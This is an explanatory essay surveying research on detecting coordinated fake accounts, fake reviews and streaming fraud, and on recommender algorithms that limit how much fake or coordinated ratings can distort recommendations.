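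*Social Fingerprinting* (2017) describes a new wave of spambots on social networks that were indistinguishable from genuine users when examined individually and could be detected only through their collective behaviour.

### Accounts that like the same pages at the same time

On Facebook, users can "like" an organization's Page. A high count makes the Page look popular, so people sell Likes. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) starts from the idea that accounts are the seller's main expense. They are hard to get and keep, so a seller uses the same ones for many customers.

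CopyCatch looks for a group of at least n accounts and m Pages in which all the accounts liked each Page within a short time of one another. Every Page has its own time window, so a seller gains nothing by serving one customer in January and the next in July. The working version also tolerates gaps, and an account belongs to the group if it matches on a set share of the Pages. The search goes roughly like this:

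1. Pick a Like at random and find the accounts that liked the same Page at about the same time.
2. Look for other Pages that many of these accounts also liked at about the same time as one another.
3. Drop the accounts that match on too few of the Pages, add any others that match, and adjust the time windows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times, with thousands of different starting points in parallel.

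Facebook keeps its detection thresholds secret, but Beutel and colleagues give an example in which the detector catches 20 accounts that like the same five Pages, with the Likes on each Page falling within one week. A seller with 1,000 accounts and 100 customers' Pages to promote could use every account on four of the Pages, because the rule requires five. On each of the other 96 Pages, only 19 accounts could act in the same week. The total is 4 × 1,000 + 96 × 19 = 5,824 Likes, compared with 100,000 without the detector.

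A cleverer seller can do better. Beutel and colleagues couldn't calculate the most such a seller could achieve, because the answer depends on a graph theory problem that has been open since 1951. A decent plan is easy to find, though they take some comfort that the best one is hard to find. If each of the 1,000 accounts likes ten of the 100 Pages at random, every Page gets about 100 Likes at once, or 10,000 in total. For any five Pages, the expected number of accounts that liked four or more of them is about 0.25, far below 20.

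Facebook ran CopyCatch on its real data. Staff investigated 22 randomly chosen clusters that CopyCatch caught in February 2013 and found that all of them were deceitful. Malicious browser extensions had produced 13 of the clusters, fake accounts five, stolen passwords two, other malware one, and social engineering one. From this sample, we can be 95% confident that at least 87% of all the clusters caught that month were deceitful.

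In 17 of the 22 clusters, the Likes came from real people whose accounts had been hijacked or who had been tricked into misusing them. These accounts had genuine histories, so a detector that looks for odd profiles would probably have missed many of them.

It's harder to know what CopyCatch missed. After eleven runs on the same data, only about 13% of the accounts caught in each new run were new, so it had probably found most of the groups that fit its definition. But this result can't show how many groups stayed below its thresholds. *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox* (2014) raises this objection and proposes a different method for attacks too small to reach the thresholds. The number of accounts CopyCatch caught fell over three months, but sellers may have either given up or learned to avoid it.

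### Synchronized logins, uploads and follows

CopyCatch relies on the fact that a user can like a Page only once. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, built a more general system, SynchroTrap, for actions that people can repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos. They expected attackers to act in loose synchrony because attackers rent or hijack a limited number of machines and their customers set deadlines.

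Two actions match if they happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour, and share either a target or an internet address, depending on the application. SynchroTrap then compares two accounts over a week:

similarity(u,v) = matched actions / (actions of u + actions of v − matched actions)

If two accounts each follow ten people on Instagram and eight of those follows match, their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. Two ordinary users who also follow ten people each but have only one match score 1/19, or 0.05. The system links every pair above a threshold, and accounts connected by a chain of links form a cluster. It then discards clusters below a minimum size, which Facebook's security team set at 200 accounts because almost every account in clusters above that size turned out to be malicious.

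The table shows one month of results, from August 2013. Facebook's specialists estimated the precision by inspecting random samples.

| Action | Campaigns | Accounts caught | Not caught by Facebook's other methods | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking Pages | 201 | 730,000 | 555,000 | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 523,000 | 99.7% |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 552,000 | 100% |
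| Installing apps | 74 | 164,000 | No comparison available | 100% |
| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | No comparison available | 100% |

The third column of figures is the most impressive because Facebook's existing systems, which watched for sudden changes in a user's activity, had missed most of these accounts. A system that ranks accounts by their friendships would also have missed some. It correctly placed many of them near the bottom, but others had enough real friends to rank in the middle or near the top.

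The precision figures may rest on small samples. Among the accounts that staff reviewed for app installation, 42.9% had been compromised through malware, 28.6% were fake, 21.4% came from social engineering and 7.1% came from other sources. These percentages match 6/14, 4/14, 3/14 and 1/14, so the sample could have been as small as 14 accounts. A perfect score on 14 accounts is compatible with a true precision of about 81%. The samples for Likes and follows must have been larger, because their figures include 99.0% and 99.7%.

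Cao and colleagues also argue that SynchroTrap limits the damage even from an attacker with unlimited accounts. To stay unnoticed, accounts that share a target have to act at different combinations of times, and the number of suitable combinations is finite. Their upper limit is the number of ways to choose half of the time slots in a detection period. For a week of 168 one-hour slots, that is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts, which is too high to constrain an attacker in practice. The practical protection is that attackers who spread out their work need more machines and miss more deadlines.

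### Fakes hidden among honest activity

Sellers also use camouflage, which means having their accounts follow celebrities or review popular products so that they look like everyone else. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, designed a score that camouflage cannot lower. For any set S of accounts and products,

score(S) = (total weight of the links inside S) / (number of accounts and products in S)

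A link is a review, or a follow on a social network. Suppose for now that every link has a weight of 1, and that 50 fake accounts have each reviewed the same 50 products. The score is 2,500 links divided by 100 accounts and products, or 25. If each account then reviews 50 bestsellers, only half of its reviews go to the seller's customers. The score of the original set is still 25, because the new links fall outside it.

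FRAUDAR gives less weight to links to popular products, since bestsellers naturally have many reviewers. A link to a product with d reviews has weight 1/log(d + 5). If the weight depended instead on how many reviews the account had written, fake accounts could reduce the weight of their own paid reviews by adding camouflage.

Checking every possible set would take far too long, so the algorithm starts with the whole network and repeatedly removes the account or product that contributes least to the total weight. It keeps the highest-scoring set found along the way, and Hooi and colleagues prove that this set scores at least half as much as the best possible one.

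The proof also limits how much fraud can hide. If the algorithm's best set has a score of g, no set in the data can score above 2g. Hooi and colleagues turn this into a limit on the number of fake links, assuming that at least half of each customer's reviews are fake. To stay within this limit on TripAdvisor data, 50 fake accounts serving between 100 and 1,000 customers would have to fill less than 2% of the possible links, which is less than one fake review per customer. The limit is looser where honest users form dense groups, as in the Amazon data, because a fake group can be equally dense without standing out.

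FRAUDAR's main test on real data used a 2009 snapshot of Twitter with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. The algorithm picked out 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68% of the possible links between the two groups present. The researchers labelled random samples of these accounts by hand, mixed with accounts the algorithm hadn't chosen, without knowing which were which.

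| Group | Fraudulent, deleted or suspended |
|---|---|
| Detected followers | 57% |
| Detected accounts that they followed | 40% |
| Other accounts with similar follower counts | 25% |
| Other accounts chosen at random | 12% |

FRAUDAR's test was fairer than Facebook's, because the labellers worked blind and used only profiles and tweets, while the algorithm used only the follows. In the samples, 41% of the detected followers and 26% of the detected accounts they followed had posted advertisements for two services that sold followers, which almost nobody in the comparison groups had done. But 43% of the detected followers showed no sign of fraud, and a quarter of comparable undetected accounts showed some. Public profiles checked seven years later are weaker evidence than Facebook's internal logs, so the gap between FRAUDAR's 57% and Facebook's 99% doesn't mean that FRAUDAR is the worse method.

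Attackers can respond to detection by synchronizing their actions less closely as well as camouflaging them. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) deals with groups that do both.

### Why a small shilling attack may escape

These detectors work well against businesses that sell Likes and followers because they reuse their accounts. Eve has only one book to promote. If she reviews it from 50 accounts, the book and its reviewers have a FRAUDAR score of 50/51 before weighting. A famous novel and its 5,000 honest reviewers score slightly higher, at 5,000/5,001. CopyCatch with a minimum of five Pages would also miss her, and SynchroTrap would discard her accounts because there are fewer than 200. The 1% attacks on MovieLens 100K needed only nine or ten accounts.

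How easily a group can be detected depends partly on the attack template it uses. If 20 accounts ran Mobasher and colleagues' segment attack, rating the same five horror films and the target in one week, they would meet the example limits for CopyCatch. The attack that worked best on item-based recommenders is therefore one of the easiest to detect as a group, unless Eve spreads the ratings over several months or varies which horror films the accounts rate.

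An operator could lower the limits to catch smaller attacks, but would then also catch more families, school classes and film clubs. Devices and IP addresses can help, since 50 accounts created on one laptop look suspicious even if they have only one book in common. A shared IP address alone is weaker evidence, since Cao and colleagues found a few on Facebook that more than 100,000 people used every day.

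### Fake reviews and fake streams in the field

Sellers on Amazon can recruit people who already have accounts, whereas laboratory attacks start with someone creating them. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studies private Facebook groups where sellers looked for reviewers. Usually, the reviewer buys the product, gives it five stars and is reimbursed by the seller. The seller therefore pays roughly the price of the product for each fake review, but the net cost is lower because Amazon passes on most of what the reviewer paid.

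The researchers followed the products' ratings, reviews and sales ranks on Amazon. After sellers bought reviews, average ratings and the number of reviews rose significantly, but only for a short time. Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews, but after an average delay of more than 100 days, by which time many sellers had already benefited.

Sellers who buy reviews may also advertise or cut prices, so a rise in sales afterward wouldn't prove that the reviews caused it. *The Market for Fake Reviews* therefore uses a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy, whose timing sellers didn't choose, and shows that manipulated ratings had a large causal effect on sales.

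Shilling experiments usually find the largest relative gains for obscure items, but many of the sellers who bought reviews had products with high ratings and plenty of reviews already. Almost none of the sellers were well-known brands. The reviewers also had real purchase histories, which serve as filler items that no template could match. The effect was measured on star ratings and sales, not on Amazon's personalized recommendations. Those may well have moved too, since a recommender that learns from purchases would learn from the extra sales.

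Detectors tested on artificial fraud may look better than they are for similar reasons. According to *CAMERA* (2026), which presents a detector for networks whose members also write text, detection is difficult partly because fraudsters hide their intent in ordinary-sounding language. This makes them substantially harder to identify than the anomalies researchers construct for benchmarks.

PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* reported in July 2026 that the French music streaming service Deezer was receiving about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks made up only 1% to 3% of all listening, but up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Fake plays of AI tracks were therefore at most about 2.6% of all streams. Deezer already excluded these fake plays from royalty payments, and it has now begun deleting the tracks that fraudsters use.

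The 85% comes from Deezer and leaves out any fake plays the company failed to detect. It also measures a different kind of attack from shilling. Streaming services pay for plays, so a fraudster can profit even if no real person hears the track, whereas a shilling attack fails unless it changes what other people see. Still, recommenders learn from plays, so fake ones can distort recommendations even when the fraudster only wants the royalties.

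Deezer has also promised to keep AI-generated music out of its algorithmic recommendations, according to Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*. This rule is simple to apply because it depends on the track and not on who played it. But *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the company's internal data show fully AI-generated music in the playlists of 57% of people, although 74% of streaming users think they have none. An AI-generated track in someone's playlist is therefore poor evidence that the account is fake. Detecting fake plays remains a problem for the whole industry, and *Le streaming musical veut mieux faire le ménage contre la fraude* (Olivier, 2026) reports that the industry made new joint commitments in September 2026.

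### When the coordinated users are real

People can also coordinate openly, with one account each. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies groups of workers or users who agree to change their own data so that a platform's algorithm learns something they want it to learn. The paper tests its theory on language models trained on freelancers' résumés.

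Suppose a job site has a million résumés and a program that sorts them into categories. A thousand workers agree to add an unusual symbol to their résumés and to choose the same category. If only ten other résumés contain the symbol, then 99% of the résumés with it are in the group's category, and an accurate program will learn to associate the two. Afterwards, adding the symbol will get almost any résumé into that category. Hardt and colleagues prove a general version:

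success ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · Δ · ξ − ε/(1 − ε)

α is the group's share of the data, and ξ is the share of everyone else's data that contains the symbol. Δ measures how strongly those other examples favour a different category, with a maximum of 1, and ε is how far the program falls short of the best possible one. In the example, α is 0.001 and ξ is 0.00001. Even if Δ is 1, the middle term is only 0.01, so the group succeeds at least 99% of the time if the program is close to optimal.

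The result depends heavily on the symbol being rare. If 1% of other people's résumés contained it, the middle term would be about 10 and the formula would guarantee nothing. A rare symbol is like a new item in a recommender, because both have hardly any honest data to outweigh the group's. So the finding that tiny groups can have significant control doesn't mean that 0.1% of users could change how the program treats ordinary résumés.

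*Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) applies the idea to music streaming. Fans want a streaming service to recommend a new song, so each adds it to a playlist. The researchers took a recommender that Deezer had used in its service and trained it on a million Spotify playlists. The recommender learns which songs tend to follow which, so the new song's position in the playlist matters.

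In one strategy, each fan places the song right after the least popular track in the playlist. Nearly half of all tracks in the data appear only once, so a single placement can be the strongest evidence about what should follow such a track. The researchers measured amplification, which is the share of other people's playlists that got the song as a recommendation divided by the share of playlists the fans controlled.

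| Share of playlists controlled | Playlists | Amplification, random position | Amplification, after the least popular track | Playlists that got the recommendation, after the least popular track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | about 200 | 0 | 22.8 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| 0.2% | about 2,000 | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

At its best, the strategy got a song about 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the training data. Larger groups did better by placing the song just before popular tracks. Fans who always put the song in the same position got it almost no extra recommendations.

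The fans need to know which tracks are unpopular, but public stream counts are a good substitute for the service's own data. When counts from 2024 were used to estimate popularity in playlists from 2010 to 2017, a group with 1% of the playlists kept more than 85% of the benefit, and a group with 0.1% kept about half.

The fans in this experiment were simulated, and the researchers picked their playlists at random. Real fans of one artist have similar playlists, which might make it harder for them to reach a wide audience. They would also make mistakes. Earlier experiments assumed perfect coordination, so *Sync or Sink* (2025) studies what happens when some members don't follow the plan properly. Rival groups can be a bigger problem. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group's success rate could drop from nearly 100% to about 25% when a second group was also active.

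### Manipulation or collective expression?

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner distinguish their strategy from shilling because the accounts are real and each playlist changes by only one song. They see it as a way for little-known artists to get recommended by a system that gives 10% of artists 80% of the recommendations. The strategy did little damage in their tests. Even when the fans controlled more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the new recommendations replaced a song the listener would have wanted, and the losses were spread across many artists.

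Other researchers see coordination as a legitimate source of power for users. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) places it in the same tradition as data strikes. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a complement to regulation and to companies' own design choices.

The argument against fans coordinating to promote an artist is that recommendation lists have a fixed number of places, so any place they gain is one that another artist loses. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that the same method could be used by famous artists, who have far more fans to recruit. The method also raises a question of honesty, because the recommender treats both the choice of a song and its position in a playlist as evidence of taste. Fans who add the song are expressing a real preference, but those who put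 it after the least popular track choose that position for its effect on the algorithm.

Beutel and colleagues quote Facebook's definition of an illegitimate Like as "a Like that doesn't come from someone truly interested in connecting with a Page". The test is sensible, but it depends on what the person was thinking. The table applies it to four cases.

| Case | Separate people? | Sincere? | What a detector can see |
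|---|---|---|---|
| Eve runs 50 accounts | No | No | A shared target, and perhaps shared devices |
| Malware likes Pages from real people's accounts | Yes, but they don't know | No | The same Pages at the same times |
| Sellers refund customers for five-star reviews | Yes | Often not | Shared products, if the customers review several |
| Fans add a song to their playlists | Yes | Probably | One shared song |

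Detectors are most useful in the first two cases, where one party controls the accounts and the control leaves traces. The last two cases are much harder to distinguish. If a record label pays 200 people to add a song after the least popular track in their playlists, and 200 unpaid fans do exactly the same, the service receives identical data from both groups. No detector that uses only this data can tell them apart. The researchers' limit of one change per playlist doesn't help either, because the paid group also stays within it.

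The missing evidence has to come from outside the ratings log. He et al. could identify the products with paid reviews because they read the groups in which sellers recruited reviewers. An operator could look for such groups, trace payments or require people to disclose them, but all of these are slower than running a program on the log.

I would count coordination as an attack when it involves deception about who is speaking or why, as with fake accounts, hijacked accounts and undisclosed payment, but not when the participants are willing fans.

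Operators using that rule still have to act on incomplete evidence. When CopyCatch flagged a group, Facebook removed some of its members' recent Likes and stopped them from liking Pages for a month, even though most of the clusters staff checked involved real people whose accounts someone else had misused. A fan club that promoted a new single every week could in principle trigger the same penalty after five weeks if at least 20 members joined in each time.

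## Limiting influence without identifying the attackers

An operator who can't tell paid fans from sincere ones can still limit how far any account or group of accounts moves the recommendations. The limit also applies to honest users, so it makes the recommendations less responsive to them even when nobody is attacking.

### Recommenders that dilute unusual ratings

A nearest-neighbour recommender is easy to manipulate partly because each prediction depends on so few people. A clustering recommender sorts users into large segments with similar tastes and predicts Alice's rating from the average of her segment. In the earlier example with 20 neighbours, nine fake profiles raised a prediction from 3.1 to 4.225. Suppose the system instead averages over a segment of 100 honest users, all of whom rated the target half a point below their own averages, and all nine fakes get into that segment.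 The prediction becomes

3.6 + (100 × (−0.5) + 9 × 2) / 109 = 3.31

Mobasher, Burke and Sandvig (2006), in *Model-Based Collaborative Filtering as a Defense Against Profile Injection Attacks*, tested recommenders based on user segments. One used probabilistic latent semantic analysis (PLSA), which treats each person as a mixture of several segments. It offered protection against attacks while keeping average accuracy comparable to that of the standard method.

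Dilution works only if enough honest users have rated the target. If only five of the 100 people in the segment have rated it, the nine fakes outnumber them and the prediction is 4.71. Attackers can also adapt. For example, Cheng and Hurley designed attack profiles specifically for clustering recommenders.

Association-rule recommenders, which Sandvig, Mobasher and Burke studied as a defence in 2007, look for combinations such as "people who liked A and B also liked C". They usually ignore combinations that occur in too few profiles. If the minimum is 5% of the 943 users in MovieLens 100K, a combination must occur in at least 48 profiles to become a rule, so nine fake profiles can't create one by themselves. But a legitimate film with 20 enthusiastic viewers can't meet the minimum either, so the system will never recommend it.

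Robust statistics offers a more general tool, the M-estimator. Ordinary matrix factorization minimizes squared errors, so one extreme rating can pull an item's vector a long way. An M-estimator limits that pull, for example by giving every error above one star the same pull as a one-star error. Suppose a film has three ratings of 2 and three of 3. One fake 5 raises the ordinary average from 2.5 to 2.86, but raises the robust estimate only to 2.67.

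If Eve adds nine fake fives instead of one, the ordinary average is 4.0 and the robust estimate is 4.33, which is worse. The fakes are the majority, so the method treats the honest ratings as outliers and limits their influence. M-estimators handle scattered errors well, but Eve's fake ratings all push the estimate in the same direction.

Mehta, Hofmann and Nejdl (2007), in *Robust Collaborative Filtering*, built a matrix factorization recommender on M-estimators. They concluded that the estimators "do not add significant stability", although the recommender could give better recommendations than existing ones. That makes sense if most of the noise in real ratings comes from careless people, who don't coordinate.

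### Making accounts earn their influence

These methods look at one table of ratings and ignore the order in which the ratings arrived. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, use the order. They borrow from prediction markets, where traders win or lose money according to whether they moved a shared forecast in the right direction. Their algorithm, the Influence Limiter, dates from 2007. For Alice's recommendations, it works like this:

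1. Every new account gets a small allowance, c/n. Here n is the number of fake accounts that the operator wants to withstand, and c is the total damage to Alice's predictions that the operator will tolerate.
2. When an account rates an item, the system works out how far the rating would move Alice's prediction. It then shrinks the move until the worst possible result costs no more than the account's allowance.
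3. If Alice later rates the item herself, the system compares the error of the prediction before and after the account's move.
4. An account that reduced the error gains that amount of allowance, and one that increased the error loses it.

Suppose the system predicts the probability that Alice will like an item, and the error is the squared distance between the prediction and the outcome (1 if she likes it, 0 if she doesn't). With n = 100 and c = 1, Bob's new account starts with an allowance of 0.01. The current prediction is 0.5, and Bob's rating would move it to 0.9. If Alice then disliked the item, the error would be 0.81 instead of 0.25, an increase of 0.56. This potential damage exceeds Bob's allowance, so the system moves the prediction only to about 0.51.

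If Alice likes the item, Bob's allowance nearly doubles, to 0.0198. If he keeps being right in the same situation, his allowance passes 0.56 after seven items, and his eighth rating has its full effect. The table repeats the calculation for other settings.

| Fake accounts to withstand (n) | Damage tolerated (c) | Starting allowance | Correct ratings before full influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 7 |
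| 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.0000001 | 24 |

Bob needs only 13 more ratings if the system must withstand ten thousand times as many fakes, because his allowance roughly doubles with each rating. This example is a favorable case for the method, though, since Bob never makes a mistake and nobody has rated the items before him. If other people had already moved the prediction to 0.9, agreeing with them would add almost nothing to his allowance.

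Resnick and Sami prove, under mild technical assumptions about the attack, that no account can do more than c/n of net damage. Together, n accounts can therefore do at most c, whatever they rate and however they coordinate. Eve can rate honestly for a year to build up her accounts' allowances and then use them to promote her own book, but by then she has improved Alice's recommendations by as much as she can later worsen them, apart from c. A rater who wants as much influence as possible also does best by rating honestly.

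How reassuring this is depends on c. With c = 1, a hundred new accounts could push one prediction from 0.5 to 1, because that does only 0.75 damage. They could do the same to every other customer, since the system keeps a separate record for each recipient. With c = 0.1, they could move the prediction only to 0.59. An operator who cares about push attacks therefore has to choose a small c, because Eve may want only one false recommendation per person.

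### The price in honest information

The Influence Limiter ignores much of the information in honest newcomers' ratings. Resnick and Sami prove that the total information lost from each genuine rater, measured as the extra prediction error summed over all that person's ratings, grows no faster than log(n/c). This bound doesn't increase with the number of ratings a person gives, so the loss matters less the more they rate.

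In 2008 they proved that no algorithm could do fundamentally better. Any recommender with the same robustness must, in the worst case, discard information on the order of log(n/c) from each genuine rater. The proof uses attackers who rate at random. If a million fake accounts flip a coin to decide whether Alice will like each item, about a thousand will have perfect records after ten items, and about one will after twenty. A system that must withstand those accounts can't give much weight to a perfect record over ten items, even though many people with such a record are well informed.

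If the number of fake accounts has no limit, no record is long enough. A robust recommender would have to discard everything genuine raters contribute, which would make it useless. The operator therefore needs a limit on how many accounts one party can open, and has to guess n in advance. If the guess is 100 and Eve opens 1,000 accounts, she can do up to ten times the tolerated damage.

The guarantee also covers only immediate damage. It counts how far an account moves Alice's prediction for one item, but not how the rating affects later predictions once the recommender has learned from it. Resnick and Sami consider this problem more serious than in a prediction market, because collaborative filtering algorithms are well known and an attacker can calculate how a rating will affect them. For example, Eve could enter ratings that are harmless in themselves but make her book look similar to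 popular ones.

### Bad recommendations under billions of fake votes

*DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) describes a defence that tolerates an unlimited number of Sybil accounts over time. This is compatible with the impossibility result because the assumptions are different. DSybil assumes that at most M Sybil accounts vote on any one item, though M can be enormous. It also relies on how honest people typically vote, whereas Resnick and Sami's lower bound covers the worst case.

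The method suits sites such as Digg, where readers voted for news stories they liked. People could buy votes there, according to Resnick and Sami. For each reader, DSybil gives every other account a number called trust, which starts at zero. The cycle goes as follows:

1. Add up the trust of the accounts that voted for each story. If the total for any story reaches a fixed threshold, recommend one of those stories. Otherwise pick a story at random.
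2. If Alice dislikes the story, halve the trust of everyone who voted for it.
3. If she likes a story that was below the threshold, share out a fixed amount of trust among the voters who had none, then double the trust of all its voters.
4. If she likes a story that was above the threshold, leave everyone's trust alone.

The last rule stops Eve from gaining trust by voting for stories that were going to be recommended anyway. It can also stop honest readers from gaining trust, and Eve can use trusted accounts to block them deliberately. Yu and colleagues prove that this tradeoff is still the best possible, up to a constant factor.

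Their bound depends on D, the smallest number of honest readers with Alice's taste who have between them voted for a given fraction f of the good stories. These people are her guides, though neither she nor the system knows who they are. If at least a share p of the available stories is good, and at most W honest people vote on any story, then

expected bad recommendations ≤ (1 + 2p)/(p · f) · D · log₂(4(W + M))

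with the logarithm rounded up. Say half the stories are good, five guides cover 60% of them, and W is 1,000. With 1,000 Sybil voters per story, Alice gets at most about 433 bad recommendations over her whole time on the site. With 10 billion, the limit is 1,200. Someone who reads 20 stories a day gets through 1,200 in two months, so the guarantee means little to an occasional visitor and a lot to someone who stays for years.

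Yu and colleagues tested DSybil on a year of Digg data, with up to 10 billion Sybil voters per story against an average of 1,239 honest ones. About 12% of the recommendations were bad. This fell to 6% for a user who had joined a day before the attack began, and to 4% for one who had used the system for a month. To keep the number of Sybil voters below 10 billion, the site would require a computer to solve a one-minute puzzle every week for each voting account. A computer can solve about 10,000 of these in a week, so an attacker would need a million hijacked computers to reach 10 billion voters.

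The result is impressive because a simple vote count would fail at such odds. But DSybil classes every item as either good or bad, so it doesn't fit a site with five-star ratings. It also assumes that Alice wants some good stories but doesn't need to see them all.

### A bound that tightens as people rate more

A third approach is to work out how far fake data can move predictions on average if the algorithm combines its data in the right way. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, study what they call linear algorithms. When such an algorithm is trained on honest and fake profiles together, its predictions of how someone will rate items are a weighted mixture of what it would have predicted from each group alone. If a fraction r of all profiles is fake, the honest part has a weight of 1 − r.

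As Alice rates more items, it becomes clearer which part of the mixture describes her, and the algorithm shifts weight towards it. The bound follows from a short argument. Let P(x) be the probability that the algorithm would give to Alice's whole sequence of ratings x if it had only honest data, and Q(x) the probability it gives with the fakes included. The mixture contains the honest part with weight 1 − r, so

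Q(x) ≥ (1 − r) · P(x), and therefore ln(P(x)/Q(x)) ≤ ln(1/(1 − r))

The right-hand side doesn't depend on how many items Alice has rated. The logarithm for the whole sequence is the sum of the logarithms for her n individual ratings, so on average

distortion per rating ≤ (1/n) · ln(1/(1 − r))

Distortion here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The square root of half the distortion limits the typical (root-mean-square) change in the predicted rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. For like-or-dislike ratings, it also limits how much the share of correct predictions can fall. The table shows this limit for 10% fake profiles, and the last column shows it for 50%.

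| Items Alice has rated | Distortion limit, 10% fake | Typical change on a 1–5 scale | Fall in correct predictions, 10% fake | Fall in correct predictions, 50% fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.92 stars | 23 points | 59 points |
| 10 | 0.0105 | 0.29 stars | 7 points | 19 points |
| 100 | 0.00105 | 0.09 stars | 2 points | 6 points |

Yan and Van Roy suggest that a site could ask newcomers to rate a minimum number of items before it recommends anything. If the system is right 80% of the time without manipulation, 21 ratings are enough to keep it at 75% when a tenth of the data is fake.

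Nearest-neighbour methods have no such bound, because a bad prediction doesn't necessarily improve the choice of neighbours. Fake profiles can stay in Alice's neighbourhood while her new ratings push honest people out of it. When Yan and Van Roy injected fake profiles into Netflix ratings, the distortion of a nearest-neighbour algorithm far exceeded the bound. Two other algorithms stayed below it, and all three were reasonably accurate. Under certain assumptions, PLSA behaves like a linear algorithm when it has plenty of data, which may explain why it resisted attacks in earlier experiments.

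This bound is weak because it limits only the average distortion. The total distortion over all of Alice's ratings can be as high as 0.105 whether she has rated one item or a hundred, and the proof doesn't rule out Eve using all of it on her own book. In that case the limit for the book is still 0.92 stars after a hundred ratings. Yan and Van Roy chose an average because an operator doesn't know how many manipulators there are or what they want, and they say their results guarantee nothing for any individual product. The bound is therefore useful against sabotage of the whole system, but less so against most shilling attacks, which have one target.

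### Certifying part of a recommendation list

Certified robustness is a proof that some part of a system's output will stay the same under every possible attack of a given size. In *PORE*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) sought such a proof because new attacks kept breaking defences that had been tested but not proven. Their method works with any recommender. It trains many copies of the recommender, each on the ratings of a small random subset of users, and each copy votes for one or more items for Alice. The items with the most votes form the final list.

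If there are few fake accounts, many of the subsets won't contain any. Eve can control only the votes of copies whose subsets include one of her accounts, whatever ratings she chooses. If an item has enough votes from clean subsets, she can't remove it from the list. For each user, the method calculates how many items, r, are safe from e fake accounts.

In the main experiments on MovieLens 100K, Jia and colleagues trained 100,000 copies of the recommender on 200 users each. Each copy voted for one film, and the final list had ten. The proof implies a limit on what these settings can guarantee. Among the subsets that include Alice, the share free of fake accounts is 79% with one fake account in the data, 31% with five and 9.5% with ten.

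Suppose all the clean copies vote for the same film, which is the best case for the defence. To push that film out of the list, Eve needs ten other films with more votes. With ten fake accounts she controls 90.5% of the votes, or 9.05% for each of ten films, just short of the clean copies' 9.5%. With eleven accounts she has 9.25% per film against 7.5%, so she can push the film out. The guarantee therefore can't extend beyond ten fake accounts, about a 1% attack, and it ends sooner in practice because real clean copies don't all vote for the same film. For MovieLens 1M, with subsets of 500 from 6,040 users, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 27 accounts, or 0.45%.

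These numbers are small, but the guarantees hold against an attacker who knows everything about the system and can have each account rate every film. The older method that Jia and colleagues adapted for comparison, which certifies one item at a time, could not guarantee anything against even one fake account on MovieLens 10M. An operator can extend the guarantee to more fake accounts by using smaller subsets, but this makes the recommendations somewhat less accurate.

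Without an attack, accuracy fell slightly or not at all. With an item-based recommender, the share of recommended films that people had rated went from 33.1% to 33.3% on MovieLens 100K and from 27.0% to 26.3% on MovieLens 1M. With a different base algorithm, the share rose on both datasets. These comparisons used larger subsets than the main experiments (300 users instead of 200 for MovieLens 100K), and at 300 users the ceiling falls to six fake accounts. Still, accuracy hardly varied with subset size over the range tested.

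PORE's main problem as a defense against shilling attacks is that it certifies the wrong thing. If it guarantees that six of Alice's ten recommendations will survive, Eve may still be able to take one of the other four places, which is all she needs. Jia and colleagues say that their guarantee covers attempts to make recommendations worse overall, and they leave attacks on a chosen target to future work. Eve's competitors would want an upper limit on how many people could ever see her book because of fake accounts. The calculation also starts from clean data, so it limits the effect of additional fakes but not of any already in the system.

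User-level differential privacy also formally caps each account's influence. It adds enough noise in training that including or excluding any one account changes the probability of each possible result by at most a fixed factor.

### When the outcome doesn't expose the attacker

The Influence Limiter and DSybil both rely on Alice to reveal who was right. This works fairly well for a news story, which she can judge in minutes, and less well for a product that breaks after a year. It works badly against nuke attacks. If fake ratings lower the prediction for a good book, the system stops recommending it, Alice never reads it, and the accounts that demoted it lose no influence for their error. Resnick and Sami list this kind of selection bias as an open problem.

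The experiment by Cosley and colleagues suggests that the attack may also influence Alice's own judgement. If Eve's accounts raise the prediction for her book and Alice then gives it an extra star because of what she saw, the system may credit Eve's accounts with an accurate forecast. The bound on damage still formally holds, since it measures error against the rating Alice gave, but that rating is no longer a good measure of what she would have thought on her own.

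### Newcomers and people with unusual tastes

Caps based on a track record also limit honest newcomers. In the table for the Influence Limiter, a site designed to withstand a million fake profiles gives Bob, the example user, full influence only after 24 correct ratings. On a site where most people rate five things and leave, that rule would give most honest users little influence. MovieLens data can't show how serious this problem is, because it leaves out casual visitors.

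New users are also the least protected when they receive recommendations. Yan and Van Roy's bound is loosest for someone with one rating, and DSybil begins by recommending stories at random. New items have a similar problem under any method that requires enough honest ratings before recommending an item. An operator could allow a higher c while a site is young and attacks are rare, then lower it.

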